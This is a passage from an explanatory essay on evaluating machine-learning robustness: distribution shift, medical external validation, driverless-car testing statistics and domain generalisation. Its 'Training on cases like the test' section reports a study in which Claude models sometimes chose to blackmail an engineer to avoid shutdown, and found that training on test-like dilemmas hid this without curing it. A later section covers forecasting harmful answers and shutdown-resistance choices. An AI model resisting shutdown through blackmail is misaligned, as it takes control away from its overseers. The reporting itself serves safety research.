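Miller, Taori and colleagues found similar straight lines for many other changes in the data in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). For more than 3,000 models, they compared accuracy on held-out data from the model's own source with accuracy on the changed data. After they rescaled the accuracies, a line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the new ImageNet images and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. When they varied training time, the amount of data or the model's settings, each change moved a model along the line but not off it.

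That supports the strategy of raising the ordinary score and expecting the rest to follow. But Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Models that were all 95% accurate on tumour slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that can reverse the positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy elsewhere. They used satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, added errors to the labels with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. The relation was negative among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones. It was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks had not fully memorised the noisy labels.

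They argue that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the correct answer. This does little harm on familiar data, but those details change in new data. In a simple simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data. The simulation's rate of label errors was extreme, but Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists also disagreed with many of the public chest X-ray labels they checked.

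### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging can produce a straight line even where many cases do not follow it. Suppose three models classify 100 images from a new hospital:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the old hospital | 70% | 80% | 90% |
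| New hospital, 60 images of one kind | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| New hospital, 40 images of another kind | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| New hospital, all 100 images | 64% | 71% | 78% |

Model C is the best at both hospitals and the worst on the 40 images.

The team's method, OODSelect, searches for such images without knowing what they have in common. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) It works as follows:

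1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the same source.
2. Run every model on the new data and record which cases it gets right.
3. Choose a size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the familiar data.
4. Measure that correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

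There are too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights in small steps that lower the correlation. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights near the chosen subset size. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% for the final measurement.

In the chest X-ray test, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then ran them on 71,433 images from a Boston hospital. Over all of these, the correlation was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the images, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse there. (The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of that size. It gives −0.83 for 50,000 images and about zero for 60,000.)

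In the other datasets, such subsets made up a smaller share of the cases. These are the largest that the researchers counted as clearly negative, meaning a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| New data | Total cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest negative subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
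| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using it does not change their conclusions. That is true for most of the datasets, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and for hospital 5, where the negative result seems to depend on a few unusual models.

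### Can a search manufacture such subsets?

Chance is a poor explanation for the negative correlations. A search through 71,433 images may find one by chance, but the final correlations come from models that the search didn't use. If better models were at least as likely as weaker ones to be right on every image, no choice of images should produce a clearly negative correlation in those models.

Because the fresh models could still resemble the ones in the search, Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the X-ray test with entirely different types of network in the search and in the final measurement. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear. Randomly chosen X-rays still had a positive correlation, 0.84 for a subset of 55,000. The X-rays that models most often got wrong had correlations between −0.44 and zero in subsets of up to 10,000, while OODSelect reached −0.99 at 10,000, so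 general difficulty cannot account for the whole effect. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than random ones would.

These controls are good evidence that better models do worse on some images, but they don't show why. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts, but wrong labels could have the same effect. If a healthy chest is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong. The test with the most-misclassified images only partly addresses this, because the search can also select mislabelled images on which weaker models happen to agree with the label.

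Better models probably did worse on far fewer individual X-rays than the 55,000 in the subset. The correlation describes average accuracy over the subset, so the search can keep many X-rays on which better models gain a little, as long as other images outweigh them, and leave out the 16,000 or so on which they gain most. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data, but that range is easy to misread for the same reason.

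A hospital would also have trouble using the result, because it needs to know which new patients are at risk. One category of disease in the lining of the lungs was more common in an X-ray subset than in the full set (68% versus 61%), but that difference is too small to identify those patients. For the photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common. The answers included frost and motion blur but were inconsistent.

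Vision-language models, which learn from images with captions, were the one exception to the pattern. When the researchers used them without further training, they kept positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images. This may not mean that they are more robust, since they had not trained specifically on either source, or may already have seen all of these public images.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference proceedings abstract that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging, but in the full paper's abstract they write "is often". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Higher benchmark accuracy usually carries over on average, but a hospital cannot assume it will for each kind of patient.

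*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found a similar effect in the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Among 56 image classifiers, higher accuracy went with better detection up to about 76% accuracy (correlation 0.38). Above that, the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.08). A single correlation over all the classifiers hid this change.

Even a test on outside data can miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. Doctors at most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so a model that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung may pass at all of them. In question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that outside test sets differ greatly in how well they reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts.

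### How often medical studies test elsewhere

External validation is the most direct check on a medical model, but most studies don't include it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 18.8% of 213 studies. None reported measures of robustness, such as how much performance drops with added noise or lower resolution.

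External validation was even rarer in kidney disease studies. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found it in 21 of 169 studies, while 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test data. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* found it in 11 of 47 diabetes studies.

Two smaller reviews found higher shares. The share was 5 of 12 studies in *Artificial intelligence for pathologic myopia classification based on the META-PM system*, which covers a severe form of short-sightedness, and 9 of 22 in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, which covers lung nodules. Several of those nine studies split their patients by date instead of place, which makes the test easier. The median test set in the lung review held only about 90 nodules.

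Suleman and colleagues looked for studies that reported both internal and external results for CT or MRI. Only six of the 342 records they found qualified. The median fall in AUC was modest, at about 0.03. In the neck-fracture study, however, specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older patients, while sensitivity hardly changed. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC.

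The typical loss is therefore small, but here too the average hides a wide spread. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, 20 studies with only internal tests had a pooled sensitivity of 0.92, and nine with external tests had 0.90. For the external tests, the prediction interval, the range in which a further study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. (The two groups of studies used different models, so the small gap between 0.92 and 0.90 does not measure what any one model lost.)

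*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists results for the same models on familiar and outside data. One brain-scan model was 96.4% accurate on its original data and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in India. A speech model fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78 on other groups of speakers. A handwriting model fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages it was not trained on. Speech and handwriting depend on language in a way that brain anatomy does not, which may explain part of the difference.

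Models can also score higher on external data than on internal data. The three externally validated studies in *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, which covers a cancer of the eye, had external scores close to or above their internal ones. In one study, AUC rose from 0.864 on internal data to 0.931 on external data, possibly because the disease progressed at different rates in the two groups of patients.

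Published results may overstate performance, since a team that expects to score poorly on an external test has less reason to run it or publish the result.

### Training on cases like the test

A developer who finds a failure can train the model on similar cases until the test score improves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tried this with its Claude language models.

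The test consisted of fictional dilemmas in which the model could act on its own. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Across three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in an average of 22% of cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI chose not to misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

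On that test alone, the problem looked almost solved. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate automated audit that the researchers had kept out of the training. They warn that such training is risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

The next experiment used training data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI never had to act. With only 3 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas, the model did equally well on the original test and better on the audit.

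Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had trained on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. That score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 than for the later models, which did not train on such dilemmas.

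The experiments used older models and an older version of the audit, so the exact percentages may not hold today. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic actions on its own in some situations.

Training can improve behaviour well beyond the training examples. OpenAI trained models to show beneficial traits in realistic conversations and found that they also behaved better in seemingly unrelated ways and were harder to steer towards harm. Like Anthropic's result with the advice data, this is more convincing than a high score on familiar dilemmas, because the tests did not closely resemble the training data.

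## How much testing rare cases need

A test can include the right kinds of cases but too few of them. A system that handles 1,000 test cases without a failure probably has a low failure rate, but that rate may not be low enough if the system will handle millions of cases.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a failure rate if it would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject, called the 95% upper bound, solves

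(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent test cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or one failure in 333. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million cases without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million cases in total, with no other failures.

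Even a system that meets the target will often fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in two million cases, it has a 22% chance of getting through three million cases without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

The test cases must also be independent and resemble the cases the system meets in operation. Replaying 3,000 scenes 1,000 times each gives three million trials but reveals little about any other scene.

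### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The rule of three gives the same answer, because 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

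It takes much more driving to show that a fleet is somewhat safer than people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, average human driving would cause about 55 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by about √44, or 6.6, by chance. The difference of 11 deaths is about 1.65 times this variation, just enough for 95% confidence. According to the paper, however, such approximations are inaccurate when there are few crashes. With no deaths, for example, the same formula gives a variation of √0, as if the result were certain.

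Driverless fleets have since driven about as far as RAND's smaller figure. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. RAND's condition also requires that nobody died over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths that a driver could not have prevented. If that death counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

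Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. American roads had about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. According to Waymo, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. Chance affects that comparison much less than it would any comparison of deaths, because far more events are involved.

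Miles driven before a software update are also weaker evidence of how safe the car is now, because an update can introduce a new fault, as one did in how Waymo's cars handled school buses.

RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven as evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, calls it more realistic to ask how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose earlier tests give a 90% chance that a car fails once in ten million trips and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100,000. After 300,000 trips without a failure, the chance that it has the higher failure rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. This short test provides a lot of reassurance, but the result depends on the initial 90%, which someone has to justify, and on the assumption that no other failure rate is possible.

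### Searching driving logs for rare scenes

Suppose a kind of scene makes up 0.003% of driving, and a developer wants 300 examples of it. Finding them by random sampling would take ten million 20-second segments, or about 55,600 hours of driving. If the system then handled all 300 examples correctly, the developer could conclude only, by the rule of three, that it fails on fewer than 1% of such scenes.

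The usual alternative is to search existing recordings. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo built a public set of 4,021 hard segments this way. Software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in its logs, so engineers could write rules for nine categories of event, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. They also had Google's Gemini model search for particular rare objects. In a trial on 6.39 million miles, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30% of them, which left roughly 0.03% of all driving. (*UniUGP* (2025) gives a figure of 0.003% for the same set, but Waymo's own count does not support it.)

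Hard scenes of any kind make up 0.03% of segments, so collecting 300 examples by random sampling would require a million segments. A search makes this practical because people review only a thousandth of the recordings.

The method depends on the labelling software detecting the relevant objects. If the software misses a mattress on the road, a rule about debris will not find that segment, and the reviewers will never see it. This is a serious weakness because objects that one detector misses are likely to be difficult for others too. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected recordings would show how much the search misses, but the sample has to be very large when the missed scenes are very rare.

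Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, relied more heavily on a language model, using Gemini to rate the difficulty of front-camera clips from the driverless-car company Motional on a scale of 1 to 10. People checked every clip rated 5 or higher and confirmed about 82% of them. The final set has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. A clip with an unusual object was included only if the object made the car brake, yield or otherwise change its behaviour. This rule excludes harmless oddities, but it could also exclude scenes where the car should have reacted and didn't.

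*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller dataset, KITScenes LongTail. The researchers chose its 1,000 scenarios from two years of recordings to emphasise road closures, accidents, roadworks, darkness, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Some of these conditions, such as darkness, are scarce in older datasets but not rare on the road.

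### Editing hazards into real scenes

Searching recorded footage cannot find events that no camera captured, so *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added hazards to photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset. It combined 850 scenes with 21 kinds of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle, to get 17,850 combinations. An AI model judged 3,446 of them suitable, software edited the images, and another automatic review kept 3,181. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163.

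Each edited scene is paired with an unedited version. The planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, receives the same speed and other non-visual inputs for both, so any change in its route must come from the edit. In ordinary recordings, by contrast, a scene with an accident also differs from one without it in location, traffic and light.

The method assumes that planners respond to an edited hazard as they would to a real one. An edited object may have slightly wrong shadows or edges, and people checking whether a picture looks plausible may miss details that affect a network. Some edits may also place the hazard too close for the car to avoid.

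### How current models score

The four driving sets measure different things, so their scores are not comparable:

| Set | Cases | What it scores | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's set | 4,021 segments | Match with paths that people rated from 0 to 10 | 7.5 to 8.0 for six submitted models (2025) |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios | Match with reference paths for several possible manoeuvres | 2.2 to 5.1 on average |
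| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips | Answers to questions about the scene, and the planned path | Training on the clips improved both |
| ExceptionDrive | 3,181 edited scenes | Whether the planned path enters the hazard area | 78% to 92% of paths did |

Older benchmarks often measure how far a model's path is from the one the human driver took. This is a poor measure when several responses are reasonable, such as stopping behind an obstacle or steering around it. For Waymo's dataset, people rated three possible paths in each scene, deducting points for faults such as dangerous or illegal driving, late reactions and needless braking. If a model's path stays close enough to one of these, it receives that path's rating. At higher speeds, close enough means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. The score falls quickly outside those limits, but never below 4.

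That minimum makes an average hard to interpret. A score of 8 could mean that a model earned 8 in every scene, or that it earned 10 in two thirds of them and, in the rest, chose a path far from any that people had rated. The best submission, Poutine, scored 7.986, but its developers had used the same scoring formula as a reward in training, so its lead may partly come from training on this measure.

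KITScenes LongTail associates scores between 3 and 5 with ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed, and most averages fell in that range. The best model, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06. It is built for driving and writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path. UniAD, an older planner that does not write out its reasoning, scored 3.29.

Wagner and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning with the paths they planned. A model might write that it should slow down for a closed lane and then plan a path at constant speed. Alpamayo 2 carried out all the actions in its reasoning in only 14% of scenarios, and the most consistent model did so in 50%. When the reasoning and the path disagreed, the written action was usually better. This suggests that some failures in rare scenes occur when a model turns a correct judgement into a path. The general-purpose models in the study,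 including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, are not among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted many of the reference answers in nuReasoning and is also one of the models tested. Human experts corrected the drafts, which reduces the model's advantage but may not remove it, because its wording and judgement shaped the answers. Huang and colleagues found that training on the clips improved planning even when the trained model no longer wrote out any reasoning.

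ExceptionDrive has the worst results. Each of the seven planners drove into the hazard area in at least 78% of the edited scenes. Adding the hazard moved their planned paths by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average. These are research planners, not the software in commercial driverless cars, and the test checks one planned path without letting the car correct it a moment later. Even so, imperfect editing alone is unlikely to explain such high rates.

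### From a score on rare scenes to a failure rate

A set chosen for rarity cannot by itself give a failure rate on the road. Suppose a system fails in 20% of hard scenes, and hard scenes make up 0.03% of driving. They then contribute failures in

0.20 × 0.0003 = 0.00006

of all segments, or six in 100,000. If the system also fails in one of every 10,000 ordinary segments, that adds almost ten in 100,000. Ordinary driving would cause more failures than the hard scenes, and a benchmark of hard scenes would contain none of them.

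The calculation also needs hard scenes in the same proportions as on the road. Engineers picked some of the scenes in Waymo's set by hand, so its mix of categories may differ. In ExceptionDrive, conflicts over signals and traffic rules make up 3.6% of cases because few of the original scenes had a suitable junction. That share does not measure how often drivers meet such conflicts. These sets are therefore better suited to comparing systems and finding faults than to estimating risk.

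### Importance sampling in simulation

A simulator can produce rare scenes as often as engineers like, and importance sampling corrects for the unnatural frequency. It uses the same kind of weights as the covariate-shift correction, but here the engineers choose the test distribution themselves. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the simulated test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scene and 0 if it does not. After n simulated scenes, the estimate is

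failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

If a test makes a scene 1,000 times more common than it is in real operation, each occurrence counts for a thousandth as much. On average, this weighting gives the true failure rate.

Suppose a child runs into the road in one scene out of 10,000, and the car fails in 1% of those scenes and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. In ordinary simulation, engineers would need 100 million runs to see about 100 failures. If they instead put a running child in half of the runs, they would see about 100 failures in 20,000 runs. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is again one in a million. This test needs 5,000 times fewer runs and is about as precise.

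This method can miss failures that the engineers did not expect. Suppose the car also fails once in every 100,000 scenes without a child, perhaps because of a reflection. Its true failure rate is then about eleven in a million. But only 10,000 of the simulated runs have no child, and there is a 90% chance that this fault appears in none of them. The engineers would usually still report about one in a million, with a narrow margin of error. They can reduce this risk by including more varied scenes, but the tests would take longer.

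The estimate also depends on p(x). If children run into the road twice as often as the engineers assumed, the resulting failures are also twice as common as estimated. The estimate is for a simulated car in a simulated world, so errors in how the simulation models sensors or other drivers' behaviour affect it too.

Importance sampling also works for language models. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test, so they study forecasts that don't require any actual failures.

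### Forecasting from near-failures

A language model may answer billions of queries after being tested on only a few thousand. If none of 1,000 test answers is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers, which allows three million in a billion. The bound doesn't account for how close each query came to producing a harmful answer, and some may have come much closer than others.

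Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a dangerous answer. The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers or calculate the model's probability of writing one particular harmful answer.
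2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives the worst query a p of 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 2%.

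In their main experiment, the researchers generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off.

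Underestimates matter most for safety. The method underestimated the worst probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. On questions where no test prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, the average error was 14 percentage points.

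The combined risk across all queries matters, as well as the risk from the worst single query. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

All these experiments drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. The researchers did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions in actual use.

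### Training models to fail more predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum show why such forecasts can be much too low. The line describes only the kinds of query in the test, so even a perfect fit to ordinary prompts gives no information about an unusually effective attack that the test missed. If one prompt in 300 is such an attack, a test of 44 prompts will probably contain none, while 891 prompts in use will probably contain several.

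They found the same problem with real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

Their remedy changes the model and leaves the forecasting method as it is. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that represents later use. They use the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This could make the model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a harmful response rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

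They tried this in a game where a small language model must keep a password secret. On passwords the model had not trained on, the forecast's average squared error fell by a factor of about 60, so a typical error shrank to roughly an eighth of its size. Simply training the model to reveal the password less often reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts.

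A model could also lower its measured risk without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first piece of text in a reply, so a trained model might have revealed the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a mismatch between the test and later use. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the later prompts contained the other types, the squared error of the original model's forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch again reduced the error by a factor of about 59. But this training requires samples of the later prompts, and a developer has no samples of attacks that nobody has invented yet. They also prove that two sources of prompts can be almost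 identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of prompts in use is large enough.

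## Closing the gap through data and training

Testing can reveal a gap, but closing it takes different data or training. The available methods depend on how much the developer knows about the setting where the system will be used. The developer may know nothing about it, have unlabelled recordings from it, know which groups it contains, or have new labelled examples.

### Varying the training images

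A developer who knows nothing about the place where a model will be used can still make the training data more varied. Data augmentation changes each training image at random, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours, adding noise or pasting the object onto another background, and keeps its label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as "feature removal", because a network cannot rely on a property that keeps changing while the label stays the same.

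Randomly varying a property of the training data assumes that the property carries no information about the answer. In pathology this is only partly true, because a slide's darkness depends partly on how many nuclei it contains, which can matter to the diagnosis. The developer also has to guess which properties will differ in real use. For example, training with random colours does not prepare a car for a new lidar with half as many beams.

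### DomainBed

If the training data come from several places, a developer can use domain generalisation methods, which look for features that work in all of them. One of them, CORAL, adds a penalty when the averages and correlations of a network's internal features differ between places. Another, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same final classifier is best everywhere. IRM should therefore rule out a metal marker that goes with pneumonia at only one hospital, but keep a cloudy patch in the lung. These methods assume that features that were stable across the training sites will also be stable at the next one.

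By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, each tested in its own way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, from seven image collections. They hid one domain at a time (such as the sketches, or the photos from one wildlife camera location), trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They compared eight methods with ordinary training, which pools the data from all the training domains and minimises the average error.

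After 45,900 training runs, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, CORAL 67.2% and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed to a larger network, augmentation and careful tuning. Some of the earlier gains probably came from comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one.

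The choice of settings also mattered. One dataset consists of coloured digits whose colour is a misleading cue. On this dataset, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. When they used labelled data from the hidden domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM can therefore work, but a developer with no data from the new domain has no way to find the right settings.

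### Has recent work changed the result?

Training methods designed to help models generalize to new domains have mostly not beaten ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ordinary training "a persistent puzzle" and quotes a 2025 finding that a better-tuned version of it beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL, one of the specialized methods, and found it about level with ordinary training on household objects (67.3% against 67.1%) and far behind on wildlife camera images (41.6% against 49.0%). CORAL was slightly ahead on both in the earlier benchmark results that the paper lists for comparison.

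Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the exercise for systems that combine video, sound, text or vibration. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. That is true of sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but it understates the gains on motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%) and on kitchen activities with all three inputs (68.1% against 63.0%). The main difficulty is choosing a method in advance, because the one that did best on kitchen video with sound came last on motor faults, below ordinary training.

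Papers on new methods still report large gains. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports a rise from 67.6% to 73.5%, and gains of about 15 points when only 5% or 10% of the training data are labeled. Given what happened to earlier claims, it seems sensible to wait for someone else to reproduce these results.

Large pretrained networks are a partial exception. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) started from a version of CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. Without further training, it scored 71.5% on five DomainBed collections. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that to 65.5%, while CLIPood, a method that keeps the network close to its pretrained state, raised it to 78.1%. Much of CLIPood's lead over ordinary fine-tuning therefore comes from avoiding the drop that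 ordinary fine-tuning causes. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) similarly reports that, with strong pretrained networks, existing methods often did no better than a simple baseline or did worse, although the paper's own method kept a clear lead.

### Aligning features between two hospitals

A hospital about to adopt a model usually has plenty of unlabelled images. Feature alignment trains the model on these together with labelled images from another hospital. In the best-known version, one network turns each image into a list of features, a second predicts the diagnosis from those features, and a third uses the same features to predict which hospital the image came from. Training adjusts the first network to make the diagnosis predictions more accurate and the hospital predictions less accurate. Once the third network does no better than chance, the features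 look the same at both hospitals, and developers hope that one diagnostic rule will work at both.

Aligning features across hospitals can do harm when the disease is more common at one of them. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of images at both. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A classifier that flags 34.2% at both could be perfect at Mount Sinai, but it would be wrong about at least 33% of the NIH images. In any yes-or-no task with fully aligned features, the error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

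Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower limit that also covers partial alignment:

error in training domain + error in use ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

Each D is a distance between the two domains, from 0 (identical) to 1. The limit applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_features. For the two hospitals with fully aligned features, the limit is only about 8%, which is looser than the simple count above. But it shows that aligning the features more closely raises the minimum error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

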